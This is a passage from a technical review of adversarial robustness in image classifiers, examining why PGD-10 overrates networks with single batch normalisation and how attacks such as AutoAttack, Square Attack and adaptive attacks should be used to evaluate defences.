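| PGD, overall limit | 29.24% | 9.15% | 20.09 points |
| CW, overall limit | 17.09% | 8.72% | 8.37 points |
| PGD, per-pixel limit | 49.33% | 36.37% | 12.96 points |
| CW, per-pixel limit | 49.24% | 36.64% | 12.60 points |

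With the overall limit, PGD overestimated the unnormalised network's robustness by at least 12 points and more than doubled the apparent harm from batch normalisation. With the per-pixel limit, the PGD and AutoAttack results agreed.

Benz and colleagues found that instance, layer and group normalisation also lowered robust accuracy in all seven combinations of network and dataset. Instance normalisation was usually the worst. On a 16-layer CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 13.44% with instance normalisation, between 26.73% and 28.92% with batch, layer or group normalisation, and 34.02% with no normalisation. The comparison of these alternatives uses PGD with the overall limit, the setting in which PGD and CW disagreed most, so their ranking is less certain than the finding about batch normalisation.

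They attribute the harm to image features that are useful for classification but easy to disturb, which batch normalisation seems to help a network learn. As evidence, they compared the loss gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly noisy copy, and found that the two directions were less similar when the network had batch normalisation. This also affects the attack, since PGD relies on the gradient staying useful from one step to the next. PGD might therefore overestimate the robustness of networks with batch normalisation, which would make the real harm larger than measured. The CW result for the 50-layer network points the other way. Running AutoAttack at these small budgets would be a good way to find out which bias is larger.

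Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, offer a mathematical reason why batch normalisation could make a network fragile. The Lipschitz constant of a network $F$ is the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that produced it:

$$\operatorname{Lip}(F) = \sup_{X\neq Y}\frac{\|F(X)-F(Y)\|}{\|X-Y\|}$$

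They prove that for any depth $m$ there are weights for which this constant is at least $C e^{\gamma m}$, with $C$ and $\gamma$ positive. The result holds even if no layer's weights can enlarge its input. The proof uses two nearly identical inputs. One is a low-rank matrix, which can be built from a few patterns, and the other is the same matrix with a trace of a new pattern added. Each normalisation step rescales the features and can enlarge that trace, until the two outputs are far apart.

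The proof concerns the worst case, and when Soleymani and colleagues tried random pairs of nearby inputs, the ratio stayed almost flat as depth increased. Their theorem also allows the normalisation to depend on the batch being processed, whereas a trained classifier normally uses fixed statistics, so the theorem does not apply directly to the networks that Galloway and Benz attacked.

The experiments tested a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 images with added noise of equal strength but different structure. Noise that introduced new patterns did far more damage than noise that only rescaled existing ones. This fits the proposed mechanism, but random noise is not an adversarial attack, and the experiments don't test whether PGD ranks networks correctly.

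### Retraining only the batch-normalisation layers

A final group of studies changes only the batch-normalisation layers. Xie and Yuille took a network trained on adversarial images and retrained these layers on clean images, which raised its clean accuracy on ImageNet from 62.3% to 73%. But a network trained on clean images still had 0% accuracy under PGD-2000 after they retrained its batch-normalisation layers on adversarial images.

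Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) got a different result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*. They started from a 20-layer network trained on clean images, retrained parts of it with ten-step PGD, and tested it with AutoAttack on 1,000 images.

| What they retrained | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Normalisation statistics | 93.6% | 0.1% |
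| Affine parameters | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Statistics and affine parameters | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| Whole network, trained from scratch on adversarial images | 82.3% | 41.6% |

Replacing only the statistics had no effect on robustness. Replacing only the affine parameters improved robustness slightly but ruined clean accuracy, probably because the old statistics no longer fitted the altered features. Replacing both recovered about 70% of the robustness of full adversarial training by changing 0.15% of the parameters. The ordinary filters must therefore have contained something useful for robustness. When Walter and colleagues kept random filters and trained only the batch-normalisation layers, robustness under AutoAttack was just 2.0%.

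Attack strength cannot easily explain why Xie and Yuille saw no robustness, because AutoAttack is a stronger attack than theirs and still left almost 30% accuracy. Their larger perturbation budget and harder dataset are more likely reasons.

In a 2025 workshop paper, *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, Zeise and Vlaar study the same question by applying adversarial training to only some layers and varying how they optimise the batch-normalisation layers. In a post about the paper, Vlaar (2025) says the idea came partly from earlier evidence that these layers can do a lot on their own, although they typically hold less than 0.2% of the parameters. The post mentions PGD as a way to generate training images. Neither the post nor the abstract names a test attack or gives a robust accuracy, so the claim in the title cannot yet be compared with the other findings.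 The AutoAttack scores of Walter and colleagues are better evidence that a few batch-normalisation parameters can make a large difference.

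## Why does PGD-10 overrate some networks far more than others?

A measured robust accuracy is the true robust accuracy plus the attack's overestimate. When two networks are compared, the measured difference therefore mixes a real difference in robustness with a difference in overestimates. Writing D for dual BN with its adversarial set, S for single BN and O for PGD-10's overestimate,

$$R^{D}_{\text{PGD}}-R^{S}_{\text{PGD}}=\big(R^{D}_{\text{true}}-R^{S}_{\text{true}}\big)+\big(O^{D}-O^{S}\big)$$

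On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, dual BN scores 1.58 points higher than single BN under PGD-10. PGD-10 overrates single BN by at least 42.72 points and dual BN by at least 5.14. If AutoAttack's scores were exact, dual BN's real advantage would be 39.16 points, and the 37.58-point difference in overestimates would cancel almost all of it.

AutoAttack's 39.16-point gap is a difference between two upper bounds, so on this evidence alone the true gap could be anything from −7.03 points, if dual BN's true robust accuracy were zero, to 46.19 points, if single BN's were. AutoAttack does sometimes make large errors. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a group of networks combined at random, which kept about 91% accuracy under AutoAttack although its true robust accuracy was below 20%. But the two networks here have no random component, and dual BN behaves like a classically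 trained network, a kind on which AutoAttack is usually close to the best known result, so the true gap is probably near 39 points.

### Missed images

PGD-10 can greatly overestimate a network's robustness either because many images are breakable or because it misses a large share of the breakable ones. The scores reported by Zhang and colleagues let us roughly separate these two causes. Clean accuracy minus AutoAttack accuracy gives the share of images that AutoAttack breaks, and PGD-10 accuracy minus AutoAttack accuracy gives the share that PGD-10 missed.

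| Budget | Network | Breakable | Missed by PGD-10 | Missed, as a share of breakable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Single BN | 81.03% | 42.72% | 53% |
| 8/255 | Dual BN, adversarial set | 36.58% | 5.14% | 14% |
| 8/255 | Dual BN, clean set | 94.81% | 0.22% | 0.2% |
| 16/255 | Single BN | 93.22% | 29.38% | 32% |
| 16/255 | Dual BN, adversarial set | 38.70% | 8.53% | 22% |
| 16/255 | Single BN with KL loss | 45.26% | 10.01% | 22% |

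At 8/255, single BN has about twice as many breakable images as dual BN's adversarial set. PGD-10 misses 14% of these images for dual BN's adversarial set and nearly four times that share for single BN. If it had missed only 14% for both, it would have overrated single BN by 11 points instead of 43.

Fragility alone doesn't produce a high miss rate. Dual BN's clean set is even more fragile than single BN, yet PGD-10 breaks almost every image that can be broken, because adversarial examples are usually easy to find for a network with no robustness. Single BN is unusual because it is very fragile but still hard for PGD-10 to break.

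That combination suggests gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist within the budget but the gradients mislead or stall the attack. Several faults can cause it, and they need different remedies. For example, a longer attack helps if the search stops too early, but not if the gradient is exactly zero.

### Too few steps, or steps too short

Whether ten steps are enough depends partly on where a pixel starts. From a random start, the distance to the edge that the gradient favours is anywhere from 0 to 2ε. If the gradient keeps the same sign throughout, the share of pixels that can reach that edge in N steps of size η is

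$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{N\eta}{2\varepsilon}\right)$$

| Attack | Longest move | Width of range | Pixels that can reach the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, ε = 8/255, step 2/255 | 20 levels | 16 levels | 100% |
| PGD-10, ε = 16/255, step 2/255 | 20 levels | 32 levels | 62.5% |
| PGD-10 of Xie and Yuille, ε = 16/255, step 1/255 | 10 levels | 32 levels | 31% |

These are best cases, because a step in the wrong direction undoes a step in the right one. Three wrong steps out of ten leave a net move of 8 levels instead of 20. If the step directions were random, a pixel would typically end up about 6 levels from its starting point.

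PGD-10's limited reach should therefore matter more at 16/255 than at 8/255. Networks trained only on adversarial images fit this pattern. Their AutoAttack accuracy was about 5 points below their PGD-10 accuracy in Pang and colleagues' 8/255 experiments, and 8 to 10 points below it in Sridhar and colleagues' 16/255 experiments. But PGD-10 overestimates single BN's accuracy more at the smaller budget. Limited reach probably adds a few points to most PGD-10 scores at the larger budget, but it cannot be the main reason for single BN's result.

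PGD-10 also used the same ten steps on both networks, so the step limit can explain the difference between them only if one network requires a longer search than the other.

An evaluator could test this explanation by running PGD on both networks with the same cross-entropy loss but more steps and several step sizes. If single BN's accuracy fell close to 7%, ten steps would have been too few.

### Vanishing cross-entropy gradients

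Rounding can erase the cross-entropy gradient completely when the correct class's logit is far ahead, as in the earlier example with logits of 200, 80, 40 and 0. Part of the gradient disappears once the lead is more than about 17, because the probability of the correct class then rounds to exactly 1 and the term that would lower its logit becomes zero.

Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of the defence's gradient was zero, and its accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 40.22% under AutoAttack. Dividing its logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. The network with the largest gap in their survey had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under targeted DLR. They did not test rescaling on that network, so its gap could have another cause.

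Hybrid training could plausibly produce large leads, since half of its loss rewards confident answers on clean images. But the single-BN network's gradients cannot have vanished on every image, because PGD-10 lowers its accuracy from 88.06% to 49.75%. Vanishing gradients could explain only why PGD-10 fails on the images that the network still classifies correctly.

The ImageNet results of Xie and Yuille also count against this explanation. Their attack was targeted, and a targeted attack normally raises the log-probability of a chosen wrong class $t$. Its gradient is

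$$\nabla_x \log p_t = (1-p_t)\,\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{i\neq t} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the correct class dominates, this is approximately $\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y$, which doesn't shrink as confidence grows. PGD-10 still overrated the single-BN network by at least 35 points. So a large overestimate can occur under single BN without vanishing gradients, though they might add to it on CIFAR-10.

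Repeating PGD-10 with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000 would show whether their scale is the problem, and would take very little compute. If it is, the same ten steps would become much more effective.

### Pursuing the wrong class

An untargeted attack can fail even with good gradients if it moves towards a class it cannot reach. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its current probability. Suppose the correct class's logit is 2 above class B's and 4 above class C's, and an attack within the budget could close at most 1.5 of the first gap but 5 of the second. Only C is reachable, but B starts with $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times C's weight, so the attack moves mostly towards B and can end with the correct class still 0.5 ahead of B.

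Croce and Hein compared untargeted and targeted DLR attacks on 24 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. On the median network, targeting each wrong class lowered robust accuracy by less than 3 points more than the untargeted attack did. On three networks, the difference was about 12 points. The targeted attack's extra steps probably don't explain the larger differences, since they gained little on most networks.

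One of the three was Zhang and Xu's adversarial interpolation network, which probably has another fault. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) removed the limit on perturbation size and found that PGD still did not reduce an adversarial interpolation network's accuracy to zero. With no limit, some perturbation can make the network misclassify any image, so PGD's search must have failed.

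A poorly chosen target class cannot explain Xie and Yuille's result, because their attack kept the same target throughout. On CIFAR-10, one could test this explanation by running ten steps towards each of the nine incorrect classes and comparing the result with nine untargeted ten-step restarts. Both use 90 steps, so any extra success from the targeted attacks would come from the choice of class.

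### A rugged loss surface

PGD works best when the loss rises steadily towards an adversarial example. On a rugged loss surface, the gradient's signs keep changing and the search can get stuck on a small local peak. The clearest evidence of this comes from research on logit pairing.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, examined a public ImageNet network that used this defence. They changed images along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random pattern of plus and minus ones, and plotted the loss at each combination. Near some images, the surface was bumpier than that of an ordinary network, and the loss was lower. Attacks needed more steps but still succeeded, and a targeted attack with up to 1,000 steps left only 0.6% accuracy. (The developers said that their own published figures came from other,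 unreleased networks.)

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) studied several related methods, including logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. They compared a default PGD attack with one that took more and larger steps, then added restarts. The default attack took 40 steps on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The strongest attack used 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on the other two datasets.

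| Dataset | Training | Default PGD | More and larger steps | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial images only | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half clean, half adversarial | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial images only | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half clean, half adversarial | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |

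On MNIST, restarts alone lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing from 39.0% to 5.0%. The attack's success depended heavily on its starting point, as one would expect on a loss surface with many local peaks. Vanishing gradients are an unlikely cause, since logit squeezing keeps logits small.

The two Tiny ImageNet networks without logit pairing resemble the single- and dual-BN case on a smaller scale. They are 0.4 points apart under PGD-10 and 6.9 under the strongest attack, and PGD-10 overrates the one that trained on clean images by more. More steps and restarts exposed the difference without a change of loss.

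Hybrid training doesn't always lead to a large overestimate. In the CIFAR-10 pair, it did about as well as training on adversarial images only, even under the strongest attack, although AutoAttack might find weaknesses in the hybrid network that PGD missed. Mosbach and colleagues trained both networks with the budget, number of steps and step size that Zhang and colleagues later used at 16/255, but they used a smaller 20-layer network and a different optimiser. The hybrid network also reached only 73.8% clean accuracy, compared with 93.70% for single BN.

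Plotting the loss around images that PGD-10 fails to break would be a useful first check on single BN. Rerunning PGD-10 from many starting points would be a better test, because it would show whether a different starting point is enough to break those images.

### The closest diagnosed case: TRADES

TRADES, like hybrid training, uses clean and adversarial images together, and a weight β sets the strength of its KL term. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that PGD-10 sometimes greatly overrates networks trained with TRADES. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, three times for each value of β, lowering the learning rate in stages. The last column here applies the earlier calculation to their averages.

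| β | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Share of breakable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.73% | 28.80% | 4.82% | 41% |
| 3 | 58.60% | 28.49% | 22.86% | 16% |
| 6 | 55.72% | 29.40% | 24.40% | 16% |

The three settings are within a point of each other under PGD-10 but almost 20 points apart under AutoAttack. As with single BN, the overrated networks have the highest clean accuracy. A higher weight on the KL term prevents this overrating, just as adding a KL term raised single BN's AutoAttack accuracy at 16/255.

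Chance also plays a part. With β = 3 and a constant learning rate, seven of ten runs showed masking, which Li and colleagues defined as PGD-10 accuracy at least 8 points above accuracy under Square Attack. Doubling the batch size from 256 to 512 reduced the count to zero out of ten, and halving it to 128 raised it to ten out of ten. Masking was rarer on CIFAR-10, appearing in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at higher values.

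Li and colleagues also report the separate attack scores that are missing for single BN. These two networks had identical settings and differed only in their random seeds:

| Attack | Regular network | Unstable network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
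| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

On the unstable network, Auto-PGD with the same loss as PGD-10 removed about half of the 18-point overestimate. Changing the loss to DLR removed only another 0.4 points, so neither the scale of the logits nor the choice of target class seems to have mattered much. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did far better than all the gradient-based searches. These results suggest that ten steps were too few and that the gradients were misleading.

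Loss plots for unstable networks were highly rugged. Li and colleagues also measured how far PGD was from finishing its search, using the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an attacked image $x^k$ with gradient $g$, it is

$$\text{FOSC}(x^k)=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1-\langle x^k-x,\ g\rangle$$

This estimates how much more the loss could rise within the budget if the loss were linear. For example, a pixel might have a budget of 8 levels in either direction and a gradient of +0.1 per level. If the attack has moved it up by 5 levels, 3 remain, so it contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. At the upper edge it contributes nothing. If the gradient then flips to −0.1, it contributes 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, because the pixel is now 16 levels from the lower edge, where the loss would be highest.

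In one epoch of the unstable run, FOSC rose sharply and gradients from different steps of the attack became less aligned, while PGD-10 accuracy barely changed. Some runs later recovered on their own. Li and colleagues also triggered recovery by adding random noise to ten batches of training images whenever FOSC was too high. This reduced the average gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack from 14.7 to 4.5 points.

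The comparison with single BN is imperfect because the TRADES training attack maximises the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy, and Li and colleagues used mainly CIFAR-100. But their study is the closest case in which anyone has examined the gradients as well as the final scores.

### Fitting the training attack

A network can learn to resist the perturbations it sees in training while remaining vulnerable to others. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described an early example in 2017, which they called label leaking. A one-step attack uses the correct label to calculate its perturbation, so the perturbation can contain information about that label. A network that learns to use this information can classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones.

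Li and colleagues saw a similar sign when training with TRADES. In some epochs of an unstable run, training accuracy was higher on adversarial images than on clean ones. They attribute this to a loss surface on which gradient-based attacks fail, rather than to a pattern in the perturbations that the network could recognise.

Catastrophic overfitting is a more sudden failure, in which a network in one-step adversarial training loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) credits Wong, Rice and Kolter with discovering it.

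In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) provide direct evidence that a network can predict labels from perturbations. After the collapse, their 18-layer CIFAR-10 network scored 75.9% on clean images, 99.3% under the one-step attack and 0.1% under PGD. They then gave each image a random label and calculated the one-step perturbation from that label. A normal network should predict the random label less than 10% of the time. The collapsed network predicted it up to about 40% of the time at 8/255 and more than 90% at 16/255.

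Resistance to the one-step attack was concentrated in a small part of the network. When He and colleagues removed one of the 64 channels in the first layer, accuracy under that attack fell by 86.3 points, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. Further training temporarily restored robustness to PGD, but the network then collapsed again.

The collapse also distorts the loss surface. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports sharp curvature close to the training images, which makes a one-step estimate of the loss unreliable. De Jorge and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding strong random noise to each image before the one-step attack and not clipping the result. The surface stayed smooth, which supports the idea that the distortion is part of the collapse.

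Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the event in much finer detail. Within 100 training batches, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same period, accuracy against an attack with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. An attack only slightly stronger than the training attack can therefore miss a severe loss of robustness.

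Pan also explains why training doesn't correct the problem. A running average of the network's recent weights stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan tested points along a straight line from these averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recalculating the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its initial value. Because the loss changes so little, training does almost nothing to push the network back towards robustness.

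PGD-10 exposes this failure in networks trained with one step. A single-BN network trained with ten steps might develop the same weakness to stronger attacks, but ordinary ten-step training usually avoids it. Multi-step training did collapse at 16/255 in experiments by He and colleagues, but only when the steps were few or large. With steps of 12/255 or more, taking more of them did not help. Zhang and colleagues used steps of 2/255, so this result doesn't explain theirs.

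Clean images in the training data seem to make the difference. For hybrid training on ImageNet, Xie and Yuille used training attacks of 20 steps of 1/255, ten of 2/255 and five of 4/255. Each attack could move a pixel by 20 levels, but those with fewer steps recalculated the gradient less often. Going from 20 steps to five eliminated single BN's remaining robustness under the 2,000-step attack. Without clean images, the same change lowered accuracy only from 38.2% to 35.9%.

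After adversarial training with five-step attacks, the network with single BN partly withstood ten small attack steps at test time but not a hundred, so training had made it robust only to a short search for adversarial examples.

### Which causes fit single BN?

No published study appears to have separated these causes in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. There are no separate AutoAttack scores, loss plots or transfer attacks for these networks, so any diagnosis has to rely on related ones.

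The best-supported explanation is that the overrated networks fit the training attack, probably by developing a rugged loss surface that defeats PGD-10. Zhang and colleagues trained with ten steps of size 2/255 and apparently tested with the same attack. Like the unstable TRADES networks, single BN combines high clean accuracy with a high miss rate, and Xie and Yuille's results show that hybrid training with single BN depends unusually strongly on the training attack. Limited reach and vanishing gradients fit the evidence less well, though either could contribute. There is too little evidence on CIFAR-10 to judge the role of target classes.

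The two-task hypothesis can explain why single BN loses robustness, but not why PGD-10 fails to detect it. The reason may be that the network fits the training attack. The training loss counts only the errors that its own ten-step attack finds. If a network has difficulty classifying both clean and adversarial images well, training could lower the loss by keeping clean accuracy high and making adversarial examples hard to find in ten steps. Dual BN would reduce this difficulty by giving each task some parameters of its own. The KL term would make it harder to lower the loss this way because it ties the clean and adversarial outputs together. This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

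### Experiments that would separate the causes

Standard checks for gradient masking would be a start, but they don't identify its cause. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) applies five of them, based on a list by Athalye and colleagues, to a new defence. The defended network kept 76.81% accuracy under one-step PGD and 44.83% under 40 steps, so the longer attack was stronger, as expected. Adversarial images from another network were weaker than the white-box attack and left 70.13%. An attack with an unlimited budget left 0%, larger budgets steadily lowered accuracy, and sampling 100,000 random points around each surviving image found no adversarial examples. AutoAttack still lowered accuracy to 39.43%, so a network can pass all five checks even when 40-step PGD overrates it by 5.4 points.

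A more informative experiment would start with the images that single BN classifies correctly after PGD-10 but not after AutoAttack. There are at least 4,272 of them at 8/255. The evaluator would then change one part of PGD-10 at a time and count how many of these images the network misclassifies after each change.

| Change to PGD-10 | Likely cause if many more images break |
|---|---|
| 100 or 1,000 steps, with several step sizes | The search was too short |
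| Ten steps after dividing the logits by a constant | Rounding removed the gradient |
| Ten steps towards each wrong class, compared with nine restarts | The attack pursued the wrong class |
| Hundreds of restarts of ten steps each | A rugged surface trapped the search |
| Square Attack, or images from a classically trained network | The gradients were misleading |

The causes can overlap. For example, a rugged surface also makes a short search less effective, so more steps and more restarts might both help. Running the same tests on dual BN would show which changes matter more for single BN.

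None of these attacks can show whether the network fitted its training attack, because that depends on how the weakness arose. Testing this would mean training single-BN networks with 5, 10, 20 and 50 PGD steps, keeping the total reach the same, and running the same series of attacks on all of them. If each network resisted attacks about as long as the one it was trained on and failed against longer ones, fitting would be the best explanation. Each setting would need several random seeds, because the TRADES results varied so much between runs.

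The random-label test of He and colleagues would add a check for label leaking that takes little compute. The evaluator would calculate PGD-10 perturbations from random labels and count how often the network predicts those labels. A rate well above 10% would mean that it uses label information in the perturbation. A rate below 10% would rule out that shortcut, but the network could still have fitted its training attack by developing a loss surface on which ten PGD steps usually fail.

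## How should robustness be measured and reported?

AutoAttack is a good default for networks with single or dual BN, but it doesn't suit every design. Croce and Hein recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence, but say it is not the ultimate attack. An evaluator should therefore check that AutoAttack suits a network before trusting the result.

### When AutoAttack is enough

RobustBench accepts only networks that meet three conditions. Croce and colleagues chose these conditions because designs that violate them often make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust.

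- The output must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image. If a network rounds its input to a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero.
- The same image must always give the same output. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and it also changes what "robust accuracy" means.
- Classification must not include an optimisation loop. If a network runs its own search on each image before classifying it, calculating gradients through that search is difficult or very expensive.

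Single BN and dual BN meet all three conditions if they use fixed normalisation statistics and, for dual BN, one chosen set of layers.

AutoAttack has automatically checked for unsuitable networks since September 2021, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. It also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based searches did. Square Attack has less information than those searches, so if it finds many adversarial examples they missed, the gradients may be misleading.

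The network that prompted this warning sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero. A tiny change to the image can switch activations on or off, which makes the output jump. The network's accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, and Croce and colleagues lowered this to 7.40% by running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack designed for the same defence. At each of 100 steps, the attack estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image, which averaged out the jumps. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had correctly shown that the published robustness was overstated, but its own figure was still far too high.

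The score can be wrong even without a warning, because Square Attack and the gradient-based searches can fail on the same images.

### Networks with random parts

If a network makes random choices while classifying, the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. The usual remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over $m$ random draws $r_1,\dots,r_m$:

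$$\bar g(x)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_k}(x),y\big)$$

Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step in their tests of randomised defences. They left out FAB because it stops very close to the decision boundary, where a small random change can undo the attack. In all nine evaluations, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, by more than 10 points in seven. The robust accuracy of one defence, which randomly deletes pixels and then reconstructs the image, fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

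Cross-entropy worked slightly better than DLR on these randomised defences, although DLR usually works better on deterministic networks. Croce and Hein explain that raising the cross-entropy keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class, so the network is more likely to misclassify the input again on the next random draw.

AutoAttack's version for randomised networks contains only gradient-based attacks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* shows how to exploit this with networks whose front end masks gradients. Ensembles that choose randomly between several such networks also defeat black-box attacks. The training recipe worked every time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper estimates that these ensembles come close to the best known AutoAttack scores despite having little real robustness. AutoAttack warns about randomised networks, but the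 paper notes that the warning is easy to miss. RobustBench's ban on randomness would exclude these ensembles.

Normalisation layers can be the source of the randomness. In *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022) replaced each batch-normalisation layer with a random choice among several types of normalisation. With $n$ types and $L$ layers there are $n^L$ possible paths through the network, so two types in 20 layers give over a million. An attacker who calculates gradients on one path will almost certainly face a different one when the network classifies the image.

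Dong and colleagues found that attacks often transfer poorly between networks with different types of normalisation. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy was around 50% when seven-step PGD attacked a network directly, but in most cases around 70% when the adversarial images were made using a network with a different type of normalisation. With ResNet-18, their method improved accuracy by 8.53 points under PGD-20 and by 2.45 points on clean images.

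The number of paths is a poor measure of security, because the attacker needs an image that fools many paths, which doesn't require guessing the right one. All the paths share the same convolutional filters, so they probably share many weaknesses. A fair test would average gradients over many paths and increase $m$ until accuracy stopped falling. If PGD samples only one path, a gain in robustness may only reflect how badly that path represents the others.

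A robustness report on a randomised network should also include the number of tries the attacker gets. If an attacked image fools the network on 30% of draws, average accuracy on that image is 70%. But an attacker who can submit it ten times has a probability of $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97%, of succeeding at least once.

### Networks that adjust at test time

Some defences adjust the image or the network itself before each classification. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-examined nine of them and found that all nine papers had overestimated robustness. These four were tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

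| What the defence adds | Published robust accuracy | Re-evaluation | Same network without the defence | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A layer that solves a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| A step that raises confidence in the current prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Noise removal by a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Image repair using a self-supervised task | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

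The first row shows how AutoAttack can be misused. The original evaluation used it partly for a transfer attack, running it on the underlying network and then testing the defended network on the resulting images. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original, so most of the transferred images were clean. In the re-evaluation, the defended network's accuracy was 60.9% on images transferred this way, and 52.2% on the highest-loss images from Auto-PGD, including those that had not fooled the underlying network.

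The defence in the second row cannot create real robustness, because raising confidence in a prediction doesn't change the prediction. But it makes the class scores almost flat, which hampers both PGD and Square Attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues therefore used RayS, an attack that sees only the predicted label. Accuracy under RayS was 66.6% with or without the defence. So a gradient-free attack that relies on class scores, such as Square Attack, is not always enough.

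Batch normalisation becomes a defence of this kind if it calculates its statistics from the images it is currently classifying. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, made this change to trained networks without retraining them. These are some of their results:

| Network | Statistics | Clean | One-step attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
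| 20 layers, CIFAR-10 | Fixed, from training | 92.1% | 48.3% | 23.1% | 23.7% |
| 20 layers, CIFAR-10 | From the test batch | 87.2% | 67.3% | 46.6% | 40.7% |
| 18 layers, ImageNet | Fixed, from training | 62.7% | 12.5% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 18 layers, ImageNet | From the test batch | 63.5% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 21.0% |

Awais and colleagues conclude that attacks shift the features, which makes the fixed statistics wrong, and that using batch statistics corrects the error. A made-up example illustrates part of this. Suppose a channel has mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.5 on clean images, and an attack adds 0.4 to it in every image. With fixed statistics, the normalised feature rises by 0.8. With batch statistics, the mean also rises by 0.4, so the shift disappears. But if only one image in a batch of 100 is adversarial, the mean rises by 0.004 and almost the whole shift remains.

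The protection may depend on the attacker altering every image in the batch in a similar way. A real attacker might control only one image, and the prediction for that image would then depend on other people's images.

The attack also has to take the batch into account. For $M$ feature values normalised together, ignoring the small constant in the denominator,

$$\frac{\partial \hat h_i}{\partial h_j}=\frac1\sigma\left(\mathbf 1[i=j]-\frac1M-\frac{\hat h_i\hat h_j}{M}\right)$$

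When a network normalises with fixed statistics, its output for one image doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, so each image can be attacked separately. With batch statistics, changing one image affects the outputs for all the others, and an attacker who controls the batch can exploit this. If the network under test uses batch statistics, an attack that calculates gradients with fixed statistics is attacking a different network. A convincing evaluation would calculate gradients through the batch statistics and report results both for an attacker who controls one image and for one who controls the whole batch.

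Awais and colleagues don't recommend batch statistics for practical use, because reliable estimates need large batches. They propose a different normalisation layer instead.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An evaluator designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how it works. Tramèr and colleagues designed such attacks for 13 published defences and circumvented all of them. The attacks reduced accuracy substantially below the levels claimed in the original papers, most of which had already included adaptive attacks.

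Some needed very little adaptation. One defence trains several networks together and encourages them to make different predictions. Its original evaluation used several attacks, but these were all similar and ran for only ten steps of ε/10. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened PGD one change at a time, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
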